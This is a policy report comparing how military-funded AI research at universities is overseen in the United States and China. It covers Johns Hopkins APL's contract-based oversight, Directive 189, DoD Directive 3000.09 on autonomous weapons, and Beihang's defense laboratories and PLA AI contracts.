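# Oversight of Military-Funded AI Research at Universities in the United States and China

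## Military money in university AI labs: the institutions and the rules

Armed forces in the United States and China pay universities to do research on artificial intelligence. The research includes mathematics that anyone may read and classified work for weapons and intelligence systems, and a single university can do both.

American military research funding is easier to count than China's. The Department of Defense (DoD, or the Pentagon) has also called itself the Department of War since 2025. Sargent (2022) reports in *Department of Defense Research, Development, Test, and Evaluation (RDT&E)* that it received $65.7 billion for research and development in fiscal year 2022, about 41% of the federal total. Universities get only part of that. The Association of American Universities, which represents leading research universities, says its members account for 67% of Pentagon-funded academic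 research. Its examples of AI work include machine learning at Johns Hopkins, virtual humans for Army training at the University of Southern California, and the security of military AI systems at Carnegie Mellon.

### How the money arrives

A University Affiliated Research Center (UARC) is a university research organization that the Department of Defense (DoD) designates, and then funds without competition, to maintain a capability it calls essential. The DoD's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDC) and University Affiliated Research Centers* lists 15, from the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, founded in 1942, to Howard University's Research Institute for Tactical Autonomy, founded in 2023. Each has a primary sponsor, a military service or agency that oversees the center for the DoD, approves all its work, and reviews it every five years.

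A university has to win a selection process to get a University Affiliated Research Center (UARC), but the center then receives most of its work without competitive bidding. The Department of Defense's *Engagement Guide* (2013), which tells Pentagon offices how to use the centers, cites a statute that permits contracts without competing bids to maintain an essential research capability at an educational institution. An office writes a statement of work, supplies the money, and adds the job as a task order under the center's long-term contract. In return, the centers generally may not compete with industry for development or production work that draws on expertise built with the same funding. They also see government and company data that ordinary contractors do not. The guide describes the centers as "answerable only to their DoD customers", even though they are part of universities.

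A federally funded research and development center (FFRDC) is a government-funded laboratory that an outside body runs under a long-term contract. Universities run two of the ten that the Pentagon supports, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. Here too, a primary sponsor approves all work and reviews the center every five years, but Congress also caps the technical staff across all ten centers. The Department of Defense puts the cap at 6,053 and says sponsors usually ask for far more. Both university-run laboratories may also answer open calls for research programs under the Department of War's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 35* (2026), a memo that rewrote the Pentagon's research contracting rules from February 2026.

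A professor in an ordinary campus department gets military money by applying for it. A Pentagon office publishes a call for proposals, often a "broad agency announcement", that names a field of interest, and scientific reviewers judge the submissions. One Department of War call with an August 2026 deadline invited proposals from historically Black colleges and tribal colleges, with the Army and Navy research offices running the program. After the scientific review, officials put the proposals they favor through a security review, checking the leading researchers' last five years for foreign funding, patents and talent programs, and for ties to blacklisted institutions. Such a grant does not make the university a UARC or give it a primary sponsor.

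China's nearest counterparts are two classes of laboratory. State key laboratories have national status and state funding, and are usually hosted by a university or research institute. Defense science and technology key laboratories are a separate national class for military research, also often hosted by universities. Military-civil fusion, the Chinese policy of having civilian universities and companies share technology, people and facilities with the military, underlies both. American officials see the policy as a bid for global technological dominance, as in the White House's *National Security Science and Technology Strategy* (2026), but this is a rival's account, and the relevant passage is more about investment than universities.

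### From 6.1 to 6.7

The Pentagon sorts research spending into numbered categories by how close the work is to use. For example, work on a hypothetical program that recognizes vehicles in drone video could fall into different categories at different stages of development.

| Code | Category | The drone software |
|---|---|---|
| 6.1 | Basic research | A professor studies why neural networks recognize an object from one angle and miss it from another. Nobody has a product in mind. |
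| 6.2 | Applied research | The team finds out whether a network can tell trucks from tanks in aerial video at all, and how blurred the video can get before it fails. |
| 6.3 | Advanced technology development | Engineers join the network to a camera and a processor and try the prototype in a simulation or field experiment. |
| 6.4 | Advanced component development and prototypes | The prototype flies on a drone in realistic conditions, with dust, bad weather and decoys. |
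| 6.5 | System development and demonstration | A contractor engineers the version the military means to buy, and testers put it through operational trials. |
| 6.6 | Management support | This money keeps the test ranges, aircraft and laboratories running. |
| 6.7 | Operational system development | Drones already in service get an upgrade, such as the ability to recognize a new type of vehicle. |

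Category 6.6 is overhead, not a stage of development. Sargent also lists a newer category, 6.8, for software pilot programs, where some AI work could well end up. The Pentagon's budget calls 6.1 to 6.3 "science and technology". Those three categories came to $21.5 billion in fiscal year 2024, or 15% of the main research and testing budget, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. The 2026 contracting rules extend the same label to 6.4 when they set out what a broad agency announcement may cover. UARCs work in all seven categories, so a laboratory's university affiliation is a poor guide to how close its work is to battlefield use.

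### The steps of secrecy

Most campus research is at the open end, where the team publishes its results and anyone can use them. In the drone example, this would be the paper on viewing angles.

Export control laws can require a license to send certain technology or technical data abroad, or to share it with a foreign citizen inside the United States. The rule on sharing matters more on a campus, because it can keep a foreign graduate student off a project whose results are not otherwise secret. A camera and processor built for a military drone might fall under these laws.

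Controlled unclassified information (CUI) is unclassified US government information that may not be freely shared. The drone's technical drawings, or a report on the conditions in which its software fails, could be CUI. A contractor that holds defense CUI must meet a federal cybersecurity standard. In July 2026 the Department of War's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 40* (2026) kept that standard in force but suspended the next phase of the program for certifying compliance, which was due that November. Pentagon offices may still ask contractors to assess themselves, so for now a university laboratory may be the only one checking that it protects this material.

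Classified research is the most restricted kind, and only people with a government security clearance may see it. Data on how a particular enemy vehicle looks to a particular sensor might be classified. In its 2026 strategy, the White House promises to roll back over-classification that keeps useful people out of the work.

### Directive 189 and whether it still stands

National Security Decision Directive 189, a short order President Reagan signed in September 1985, largely determines which of these steps applies to a professor's grant. U.S. officials feared at the time that the Soviet bloc was collecting American technology. A National Academy of Sciences panel had studied the leaks three years earlier and concluded that universities and open science were a minor channel.

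The White House directive *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985) defines fundamental research as basic and applied research in science and engineering whose results researchers ordinarily publish and share broadly. The definition excludes proprietary research and product development. The products of fundamental research are to remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". If national security requires control, agencies must use classification. Each agency must decide whether to classify the research before it makes an award, and must review its grants periodically. An agency may not restrict how researchers conduct or report unclassified fundamental research, "except as provided in applicable U.S. Statutes".

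The practical effect is that federally funded fundamental research is either open or classified, and agencies are not supposed to create categories in between. *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, an early article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, described relief among academics but also pointed to a loophole. The exception for statutes is wide, since Congress can pass new ones at any time.

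The Pentagon has reaffirmed the policy more than once. In 2010 Under Secretary Ashton Carter told the department not to restrict disclosure of fundamental research results unless the research was classified (Federation of American Scientists, 2010). Directive 189 still stands, and the Department of War (2026) cites it for the definition of fundamental research in the decision matrix that officials use in the security review of research proposals. But two developments have narrowed what the directive protects.

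A project can lose its status as fundamental research. In 2001 COGR, an association of research universities, read the directive as freeing such research from export controls altogether. But the National Research Council's *Assessment of Department of Defense Basic Research* (2005) warned that if the Pentagon puts export controls on a 6.1 project, the project no longer counts as basic research in the directive's sense. Likewise, the Pentagon has created contract terms to ensure that it does not treat projects with controlled unclassified information (CUI) as fundamental research, according to the National Academies' *Confucius Institutes at U.S. Institutions of Higher Education* (2023). This keeps to the letter of the directive, but a project's status then depends heavily on what a contracting officer writes into the award and whether the university objects before signing.

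Congress has also barred the Pentagon, starting in fiscal year 2026, from funding fundamental research done in collaboration with any institution on the Section 1286 list, the Pentagon's list of foreign institutions that it considers a threat to US-funded research. An assistant secretary can waive the ban case by case. The ban is consistent with the directive, which allows only statutes to restrict the conduct of unclassified research. The Department of War matrix goes further, prohibiting researchers from working with entities on thirteen lists or using their equipment. It bases this wider ban on two Pentagon memoranda, which is harder to reconcile with the directive because memoranda are not statutes. None of these rules prevents professors from publishing their research.

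### Three things called oversight

Whether research is classified is a separate question from whether it is dangerous. A risky capability is an AI ability, such as finding software flaws or selecting targets, that could cause serious harm if misused, stolen or poorly controlled. A 6.1 grant could produce a program that finds flaws in widely used software, and that program could appear in an open journal, while a classified program that schedules truck repairs may threaten nobody. Directive 189 has officials ask whether national security requires classification, but neither the directive nor the budget categories include a separate test for harm to the public.

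This is why "oversight" causes confusion. Officials often use it to mean protecting secrets by screening professors' foreign ties, guarding controlled unclassified information (CUI) and checking clearances. Most of the Pentagon's 2026 rules for universities serve this purpose. University administrators may instead mean protecting people who take part in research. In the United States, an institutional review board (IRB) must approve research on human subjects. Department of War contracting rules also require a clause on protecting them in every contract that may involve such research, whichever part of the department is paying.

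The remaining meaning of oversight is judging whether anyone should build a capability and who should get it afterwards. American rules cover this less fully. The best-known one is DoD Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapon systems. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11*, the president ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and then review it every year. But it covers only weapons, and a campus study of image recognition is a long way from being one. A UARC's sponsor approves every task, but when the Department of Defense set out in 2013 what the five-year review examines, it listed relevance to the mission, performance, cost and conflicts of interest, and did not mention danger. A duty to weigh danger could still exist in the separate management plan that governs the centers, or in classified instructions. Outside advisers may also find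 it harder to slow a program down, because in its 2026 strategy the White House told agencies to treat advisory boards as a source of advice and not to let them impose requirements on programs, even de facto.

China requires organizations that do ethically sensitive research, including in AI, to have a science and technology ethics committee. This requirement does not by itself determine how much authority the committee has over military work.

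### Four questions, and the evidence for answering them

The same four questions apply to a UARC in Maryland and a defense laboratory in Beijing: who approves the work, who can see it, who does it (and whether they include students), and who can stop it or withhold its results. These may be different people. A sponsor may approve a project that the university's own faculty cannot see, and a review board that can halt a study may have no say over the resulting software.

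Public evidence is thin in both countries. Chinese defense laboratories do much of their work in secret, and the rules for that work may be secret too, so failing to find a rule does not prove that none exists. The same caution applies to the United States, although it publishes far more. The Congressional Research Service counts money for classified research under budget category 6.7, whatever stage the research has reached, so the budget categories cannot show how much secret work is basic or applied. The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Federal obligations to University Affiliated Research Centers for R&D plant* shows zero dollars for all 15 UARCs in fiscal year 2024, but that table covers only facilities, not research. In August 2026, the Pentagon ordered 30 universities to audit their foreign partnerships but did not name them. The public learned of three, Harvard,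 MIT and Johns Hopkins, from an anonymous official cited in *Pentagon orders audit of 30 universities' partnerships with foreign institutions* (Hollingsworth, 2026).

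## Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory: oversight by contract

The Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) is part of Johns Hopkins University, but the Navy is its primary sponsor and the Pentagon oversees its work mainly through contracts. It is the largest University Affiliated Research Center (UARC). *Industry Day* (McBride, 2022), an Air Force briefing on a new center that Howard University now hosts, ranked the Georgia Tech Research Institute second among the 14 UARCs at the time. According to APL's *Annual Report 2025* (2025), the laboratory had 190 government sponsors, 475 industry partners and 111 subcontracts to 50 universities in fiscal year 2025.

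The Department of Defense's *University Affiliated Research Center (UARC) Management Plan* (2010) requires a center to average more than $6 million a year in noncompetitive Pentagon contracts, although centers founded before fiscal year 2010 keep an older threshold of $2 million. The primary sponsor collects each center's funding and staffing figures every year and sends them to the Pentagon's research office, but the plan does not require anyone to publish them.

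### A laboratory apart from the campus

APL is a limited liability company under the university, with its own director, general counsel and security department. It is in Laurel, Maryland, about halfway between Washington and the main Johns Hopkins campus in Baltimore, and has field offices elsewhere, including in Colorado Springs and at Hill Air Force Base in Utah.

Some of APL's work is close to combat. In 2025 Cerberus, a prototype planning tool that APL developed with the Missile Defense Agency, went aboard a destroyer. A round-the-clock APL team also supplied more than 100 mission packages for ships with the Aegis missile defense system, after Navy crews had faced two years of missile and drone attacks in the Red Sea.

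AI projects at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) range from war games to robotics. GenWar Lab, which APL launched in 2025, uses large language models (the technology behind chatbots) in war games. Players ask for advice or give orders in ordinary language, and a simulation computes the results. APL and Microsoft built MAESTRO, an AI agent that turns a plain-language request into instructions for a team of different kinds of robots. In a September demonstration, an APL engineer gave it tasks such as searching an area for a cold bag, which required it to choose a robot with the right sensor, plan a route and check the result. In the Full Scene Extraction project, robots plan the steps of a task themselves. APL reports that a robot can now complete on its first try a task that once took several weeks of simulated training.

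Neither robot project is a weapon, but APL lists both disaster response and the battlefield as possible uses for its work with Microsoft. Software that can find a cold bag could presumably be trained to find a person. A laboratory like this is difficult to oversee in large part because someone has to consider later uses while the research is still at an early stage.

### One task, from request to review

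Suppose a Navy planning office wants software for a group of drone boats that would search a stretch of sea, tell warships from fishing boats, and rank the warships as targets. The 2010 management plan divides responsibility for this kind of work among three Pentagon bodies, and the Department of Defense's 2013 engagement guide gives a hypothetical Navy example of which bodies these might be.

The office that wants and pays for the work is called the "tasking activity". In the guide's example, this is N81, the Navy's Assessment Branch. The tasking activity has to define a task within APL's core competencies, the areas of expertise the Pentagon has approved for the laboratory, and explain why APL is the best choice. It also records the budget category, which might be 6.2 for an early study of whether the software can recognize ships at all.

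This first requirement is easy to meet, since almost any military AI project would seem to fit at least one of APL's core competencies. In 2013 there were eight, including submarine security, guided missiles, and information technology for command and intelligence. The eighth was research on almost any topic important to the Pentagon, as long as it applied the other seven.

The "contracting activity", in this example the Naval Sea Systems Command, then checks that the job fits APL's mission and that the laboratory has a conflict-of-interest policy. The contract usually pays APL's costs plus a fixed fee, and it sets out how the Navy will judge technical quality, responsiveness, value, cost and timeliness. The boat software then gets its own task order, with deliverables, a schedule and a budget.

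The Navy as a whole is the primary sponsor. It passes on Pentagon guidance, updates the definition of APL's mission, and helps prioritize its work. But under the Department of Defense's 2010 plan, neither the primary sponsor nor the contracting activity may reject work from another part of the Pentagon "without sufficient cause". The plan does not define sufficient cause. An official who thought the boats too dangerous could argue that danger qualifies, but would have to show why APL should not do the work.

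The office that ordered the work monitors performance and cost while it is under way. The primary sponsor chairs a broader comprehensive review when APL's main contract comes up for renewal, normally every five years. The reviewers examine relevance, performance, cost and conflicts of interest, and check that every task fits the laboratory's mission and core competencies.

The sponsor sends its findings to the Pentagon's research office, which has to approve the review. The report is due 60 days before the new contract. A two-year project on drone boats could therefore start and finish without a comprehensive review. If there were one, the reviewers would ask whether APL was the right place to build the software and whether it had done so at a fair price.

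Some of the laboratory's work is outside this system. The plan covers only contracts that the Pentagon awards without competition to maintain an essential capability, not money that a center receives under other legal authorities or from other sources. That other money can pay for a large share of a center's work. In 2013, the University of Washington's Applied Physics Laboratory, a separate center, paid for its basic ocean research almost entirely with competitive grants. Johns Hopkins APL's partnership with Microsoft may also be outside the plan, depending on who paid for it, though the guide does require centers to screen their work for industry for conflicts of interest and document it.

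### What the plan leaves out

The plan includes no test for hazardous capabilities and no ethics review. If the Pentagon required all its centers to weigh the dangers of their projects, that requirement would probably appear in the plan. The plan also does not mention students or include a rule on when a center may publish.

The closest thing is the conflict-of-interest policy, which is meant to keep a center's advice honest. The 2013 guide allows centers to help the Pentagon draft policies and regulations, choose contractors and prepare answers to freedom-of-information requests, if the sponsor supervises them adequately. A center could therefore help write the rules for a kind of technology that it also builds. Another provision requires a center that makes its capabilities available to one industry partner to make them equally available to all potential partners. This is fair to the companies,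 but equal access may not be desirable if the capability is a program that finds flaws in other people's software.

The public text shows that the Pentagon did not make a safety review a general condition of running a UARC. APL may still consider the dangers of what it builds. The plan allows contracts to include "other requirements as appropriate", so a Navy contract could require a safety review without the public knowing. APL may also have strict internal rules or classified instructions.

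The plan leaves the Navy, as sponsor, to decide whether a useful capability is too dangerous to create. There is a reasonable case for this. Navy officials have the clearances to see a whole project, know what adversaries are building, and answer to elected leaders, whereas a campus ethics committee without clearances would see only a summary. But the Navy is not well placed to make this decision, because it has a fleet to protect and wants the software, and the plan does not involve anyone else in the decision.

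### Whether the 2010 plan still applies

The 2010 plan remains in effect "until superseded", and no public replacement has been found. The Department of Defense's current web page on its research centers cites an instruction for federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs) but none for university-affiliated research centers (UARCs).

The rules may have changed since then, though. APL's 2025 annual report quotes a "Department of War UARC Engagement Guide", and the quoted words do not appear in the 2013 guide. A newer guide probably exists, since the Pentagon only began using the name "Department of War" in 2025. The current web page also makes the primary sponsor responsible for "approving all work executed by the UARC". The 2010 plan gives the sponsor no such general power, and even limits its freedom to refuse work. The Pentagon may have revised the plan without publishing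 the new version, or the web page may be a loose summary. The difference is considerable for the drone boats, because a sponsor that must approve every task has a real opportunity to refuse.

Only the under secretary of defense for research and engineering can establish, transfer or terminate a university-affiliated research center (UARC).

### What the university can see and stop

The management plan, which is the document that sets policy, binds centers to any limits set by their parent university and "does not usurp the authority of university boards of directors, trustees". The engagement guide's phrase "answerable only to their DoD customers" may suggest that the university has no say, but it comes in a passage about independent advice and seems mainly to mean that a center has no shareholders to please.

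Formally, the trustees of Johns Hopkins could forbid APL to work on software that selects targets. The Pentagon could respond by moving the work, or in the extreme case the center, to another university. That threat would give the trustees a reason not to use this power, but they would still have it.

The university exercises its authority through APL's Board of Managers. APL's 2025 report lists 14 members. Six are university trustees, including the university's president, Ronald Daniels, and the chair of the trustees, Jeffrey Barber. Four are retired admirals or generals, one of whom is also a trustee. Others include a former national security advisor and a former under secretary of defense for acquisition. The report does not identify any member as a serving professor or a student. The board is well equipped to judge whether APL is useful to the military, but less likely to ask whether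 a university should be doing the work.

How much the board sees is not public. Board members do not automatically receive a security clearance, and the annual report does not list which members have one. Several of the former officers and officials on the board may well see more than the trustees who nominally represent the university.

Professors and students see parts of the laboratory because they work with it. APL collaborates with more than a dozen Johns Hopkins centers, including the new Data Science and AI Institute. It hosts 14 of the 23 programs in the engineering school's graduate program for working professionals, and APL staff chair them. The university's school of international studies runs a program with the US Space Force in which APL offers classified research opportunities. Undergraduates and graduate students can take internships beside APL staff, and since 2014 interns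 have worked on projects including ballistic missile systems and computer vision. Neither this contact nor the management plan gives the faculty as a body a right to examine the list of projects.

Some Johns Hopkins students have protested against their university's part in military research. The plan gives them no formal way to object to a project, so their best route is to persuade the trustees. The university's president and the chair of its trustees both help govern the laboratory, which suggests that they do not regard it as a separate business. APL publicly defends its work as protecting American forces and serving the public interest, and its annual report presents medical research and spacecraft alongside missiles. The value of this work is a fair answer to critics who think it does no good, but it does little to address the view that people on campus should have a say in it.

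The Pentagon's own recent scrutiny of universities does not fill the gap. Its August 2026 audit, which reportedly included Johns Hopkins, concerned foreign partnerships.

### A later check, for weapons only

The Pentagon does have a review that deals directly with danger, but it comes later and applies only to some weapons. The current version of Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. American policy does not prohibit such weapons, as the Congressional Research Service notes in a primer updated in March 2026. The directive requires senior officials to approve most of them twice.

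The first approval, before "formal development", must come from the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. They have to verify that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and that the weapon will keep to the intended time and area. Its design must also minimize failures and account for risks to people and things that are not targets. There must be a plan for realistic testing, a plan for following the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, and a preliminary legal review. The second approval comes before the military puts the weapon into use. At that stage the under secretary for acquisition replaces the one for research, and the officials want evidence from the tests.

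These questions are much harder than anything in the UARC plan. The problem for a university laboratory is that officials don't have to ask them until formal development begins. In a major program, that is at "Milestone B", the decision to start engineering a product for the military to buy. In smaller programs, it is after a preliminary design review, once the technology has matured. In budget terms, this is roughly where 6.4 ends and 6.5 begins. APL could do the basic research for the drone boats, train the software, build a prototype and try it at sea before the senior officials had to approve anything.

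The directive has some relevance before then. Its general policy on human judgment covers design as well as use, and the military services may support only weapons that are consistent with it. A service can also ask a Pentagon working group for early advice on a particular weapon, but everyone in that group must be a federal employee or a serving member of the military, so the university is not represented there either.

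Small changes to the drone boats would determine whether the senior review applies at all:

| What the software does | Senior review under the 2023 directive |
|---|---|
| Finds and identifies ships from an unarmed boat | None; the directive does not cover unarmed platforms |
| Ranks targets for an armed boat, but an operator chooses which to attack | None; the weapon is semi-autonomous |
| Shoots down incoming missiles to protect a crewed ship, with an operator able to stop it | None; this kind of defense is exempt |
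| Chooses enemy ships and attacks them without further human action | Required before formal development and again before use |
| Breaks into an enemy ship's computers | None; the directive does not cover cyber capabilities |

The first and last rows matter most for university AI research. Target-recognition software may spend years on unarmed platforms, and a program that attacks computers could do great harm without coming under the directive. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the senior review when military need is urgent.

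*Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, addresses the weak point in this scheme. It argues that the Pentagon should treat the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike as a weapon system in its own right. A laboratory's targeting software could then need a review even if somebody else built the boat. That would suit places like APL, where the software may be the main product, but it would not solve the timing problem unless the Pentagon also moved the review earlier.

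### The directive in practice and in 2026

It is unclear how often the Pentagon has used the senior review. In 2019, seven years after the original directive, a spokesperson told Breaking Defense, a trade publication, that no weapon had yet been required to undergo it. Either no program had met the criteria or the Pentagon had granted waivers. After the 2023 revision, the Pentagon would not tell reporters whether particular weapons had been reviewed, despite repeated questions, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). Secrecy about individual weapons is understandable, but without even a count of reviews, outsiders cannot tell whether the process is demanding or hardly ever used.

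More recent evidence concerns the Pentagon's guidelines for responsible AI, which the directive applies to weapons. Among other things, they call for testing AI throughout its life and being able to switch off a system that misbehaves. *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026) describes an October report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. Officials had acknowledged that AI projects, including weapons, did not always closely follow the guidelines. The auditors surveyed projects that included work on seeing through camouflage and recognizing targets, which APL or another university center might well do. The finding is about the Pentagon in general and does not show that APL broke any rule, but it is a reason not to assume that the later check will catch what the earlier one missed.

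On June 5, 2026, the president set a 90-day deadline for updating the directive. The deadline passed on September 3, and by early December there was no public sign of a new version. The 2023 text is therefore the latest one available, though the Pentagon could have changed its practice or issued new instructions privately.

The haste worried some in Congress. Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote to the defense secretary a week after the order to ask how the Pentagon would protect American and allied forces if it fielded weapons faster, compressed their testing or curtailed human judgment over the use of force. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) described officials hurrying to meet the deadline. By July a Senate panel had approved its own rules for AI and autonomous weapons, while the House had a sparer version,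 according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. A statute would be harder to rewrite in 90 days than a directive. But unless it also covered research, APL's work on the drone boats would still begin with a task order from the Navy.

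## Beihang University: oversight in China's state and defense laboratories

Beihang University, formally the Beijing University of Aeronautics and Astronautics, is known for its research on military aviation. It is one of the Seven Sons of National Defense, seven public universities with close ties to the arms industry and to China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA). A national defense laboratory at Beihang can be part of an ordinary school of the university, whereas Johns Hopkins put its largest military laboratory in a separate company off campus. No known public document like the Pentagon's management plan explains who approves such a laboratory's work, so outsiders have to infer how oversight works from general rules, contract notices, patents and American research.

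### State laboratories and defense laboratories

State key laboratories work on everything from nervous diseases to computer displays. The Ministry of Science and Technology awards the title, and the ministry or company responsible for the host institution supervises the laboratory. *China's State Key Laboratory System*, a study by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), counted 469 laboratories before the recent reorganization. Government bodies, including the Ministry of Education, ran 285, and companies ran 184.

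China set up its first defense science and technology key laboratories in 1991 as the military counterpart to its state key laboratories. *China's Defense S&T Key Lab System* (2025), a directory by the US Air Force's China Aerospace Studies Institute (CASI), profiles 98 of them, though there may well be more, and describes them as the best funded in China's military research. The previous edition had 56, which the institute took from an online list apparently copied from a defunct government website.

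Universities, state-owned arms companies and the military run defense laboratories. CASI found that university laboratories were generally the most open about their work and military laboratories the least. Defense laboratories at universities like Beihang are therefore probably the easiest to study, but they may not be typical.

It is harder to establish who evaluates a defense laboratory. In 2016 the State Administration of Science, Technology and Industry for National Defense (SASTIND), which regulates the arms industry, called for new national defense laboratories, according to Kania's (2023) testimony to a US congressional commission, *The Competitive Challenge of Military-Civil Fusion*. But Stoff, Sava and Eads (2026) acknowledge in *Are Research Security Policies in the US Working?* that China's criteria for designating a defense laboratory are unclear. They add that the distinction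 "may, in practice, be a semantic exercise", because many other Chinese laboratories also do classified work or cooperate with the PLA. No public rules for evaluating defense laboratories have been found either, though secret rules may exist.

### The reorganization since 2022

In 2017 the science ministry announced plans to merge overlapping state key laboratories and bring them closer to companies. The science and finance ministries aimed to have 700 of these laboratories by 2020, according to China Policy's *State labs to curb duplication and improve links with enterprise*. China missed that target. In January 2021 the South China Morning Post, a Hong Kong newspaper, reported that the science ministry planned to realign hundreds of laboratories with the country's technology priorities.

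In August 2022, the Ministry of Education told universities to speed up the reorganization of their laboratories, according to a Peking University study by Zhou, Huang and Liu (2023). The order promoted "organized research", in which institutions direct teams toward national goals and leave less to the interests of individual professors. In *Strategic thoughts on reconstruction of state key laboratories under new nationwide system*, Sun (2022), of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, traces the reform back to the national mobilization that produced China's first nuclear weapons, missiles and satellite, and sees the laboratories as a way to build a new version of that system.

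The best-documented results of the reform are civilian, though the model may be military. In Hong Kong in 2025, the science ministry merged 16 laboratories into 12, approved three new ones, and withdrew the title from four, including centers for medicinal plants and environmental analysis, according to The Quantum Insider's *China Refocuses Hong Kong Labs on Quantum and National Priorities* (2025). A laboratory of molecular neuroscience became one for "nervous system disorders", with instructions to work on illnesses such as Alzheimer's. The Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2025) reported that 19 laboratories in Hong Kong and Macao received new plaques that August.

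Reorganized state key laboratories are now called "national key laboratories" in Chinese, though English-language sources use both terms. "National laboratories" are a separate, smaller class that IGCC (2023), a University of California research institute, places at the top of the hierarchy.

The reorganization also brought the laboratories closer to the Communist Party's leadership. In March 2023 China announced a broader overhaul of its science system, and the science ministry is now the executive arm of the Party's Central Science and Technology Commission, according to NSF SECURE Analytics' *China Refocuses Its Science and Technology Ecosystem on Innovation and Security* (2025). Naughton (2023) expects that putting research under security priorities and cutting it off from foreign partners will badly harm Chinese science.

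The reform matters for oversight mainly because it shows that the ministry can and does redirect university laboratories or take away their status. In the Hong Kong cases, the reasons were duplication and national strategy. It is less clear how far the reorganization has reached the defense laboratories.

### The chain of authority

Tianjin Science and Technology Bureau (2022) issued the most detailed public rules on how a university, an academic committee and a regulator share control of a laboratory. The rules apply to the city's own key laboratories, not to Beihang or any national laboratory. But Tianjin gives its best laboratories priority when it recommends candidates for national status, so the national system is unlikely to be completely different.

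In Tianjin, a laboratory that wants to change its main line of research must justify the change to its academic committee, which advises on the science. The host institution then reviews the change and reports it to the city. The host assesses the laboratory every year, and the city periodically has experts evaluate the laboratory's research quality, staff, training, exchanges with other researchers, and management. A laboratory with a poor result has a year to improve, and one that fails loses its title.

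The evaluation criteria do not include danger, nor do the Pentagon's five-year reviews of its university centers. The Tianjin Science and Technology Bureau does make laboratories responsible for managing research ethics day to day, and it requires them to follow secrecy rules when they publish or collaborate. If Beihang has similar rules, a laboratory that moved from air traffic control into drone swarms would have to justify the change to its academic committee, but one already working on swarms might be able to start a much more dangerous swarm project without doing so.

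The university is the next level of oversight above the laboratory. China's Higher Education Law puts the president of a public university under the leadership of its Party committee. The committee could presumably stop a project, but it seems to have little reason to stop one that serves a national priority.

The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology oversees Beihang and the other Seven Sons, whereas most of China's well-known civilian universities come under the Ministry of Education. The industry ministry has a department that promotes military-civil fusion, as Kania notes. SASTIND, the arms industry regulator, is part of the same ministry. By 2019, at least 68 universities were officially part of the defense system or supervised by SASTIND.

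The military side of the chain leads to the Central Military Commission (CMC), which commands the PLA. The CMC's Equipment Development Department has run a website for military purchasing since 2015, and its Science and Technology Commission has an office for turning research into military applications. A Party commission on military-civil fusion, headed by Xi Jinping, has coordinated policy from above since 2017. Kania finds it difficult to tell whether all these bodies coordinate well.

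A Beihang project on drone swarms could therefore have several supervisors, each with the power to end it, but most of them exist to strengthen the military or the industries that supply it. The Navy has the same conflict of interest when it decides what the Applied Physics Laboratory should build. However, Johns Hopkins has trustees who do not answer to the Navy, while Beihang's leaders, its ministry and its military customers all answer to the Party.

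### Beihang's laboratories

One easily identified defense laboratory at Beihang studies how air and heat move through jet engines, not AI. It belongs to the School of Energy and Propulsion Engineering. Its full Chinese name includes the words for "defense science and technology", but a CASI database also lists several English names without them, such as "National Key Laboratory on Aero-engines". Stoff and colleagues found that most of the defense laboratories they studied drop "defense" from their official English titles. A researcher who reads only English could easily mistake such a laboratory for an ordinary state key laboratory.

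Defense laboratories also publish a good deal. Stoff and colleagues found almost 1,800 articles from January 2019 to July 2025 that American researchers had written with people at 45 Chinese defense laboratories. The American coauthors presumably knew what was in their own articles, but they may have known much less about the rest of the laboratory's work or what the PLA would do with it.

Beihang has also hosted state key laboratories for software development and virtual reality, fields much closer to AI. Both fields have obvious civilian and military uses, the latter including flight simulators. But the clearest published example of Beihang's military AI work, a 2025 patent filing on drone swarms, has no known connection to either laboratory. There is enough public evidence to draw conclusions about the university's military AI work, but not to trace a single AI laboratory's work from its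 budget to its results.

### Contracts with the army

The PLA's own purchasing notices show how much AI work universities openly do for it. For the CSET study *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025) collected 2,857 AI-related contract notices that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. They found the notices with keyword searches, used language models to sort them and extract the details, and checked some of the results by hand. They defined AI-related work broadly, including autonomous vehicles, virtual reality and logistics.

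The notices named 1,560 winning organizations. The researchers looked more closely at the 338 that had won at least two contracts. Among these, companies that did not report any state ownership won 764 contracts, and research institutions won 423, or about 15% of all the notices. The Chinese Academy of Sciences, which runs research institutes across the country, won 92 of those 423. Universities and a few other laboratories won the rest, about 12% of all the notices. The Seven Sons won 114, or 4%. Including universities that won only one contract would raise these figures.

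Beihang was among the top 15 winners of any kind, together with two other Seven Sons, Northwestern Polytechnical University and the Beijing Institute of Technology. Several civilian universities won contracts too:

| University | Type | AI-related contracts | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northwestern Polytechnical | Seven Sons | 33 | Designing and testing an algorithm, for almost $700,000 |
| Shanghai Jiao Tong | Civilian | 15 | Controlling a neural network that makes decisions |
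| Harbin Engineering | Seven Sons | 10 | Replanning the missions of underwater drone swarms |
| Tsinghua | Civilian | 7 | Generating virtual targets for drones |
| Beijing Jiaotong | Civilian | 7 | Measuring uncertainty in deep reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error |
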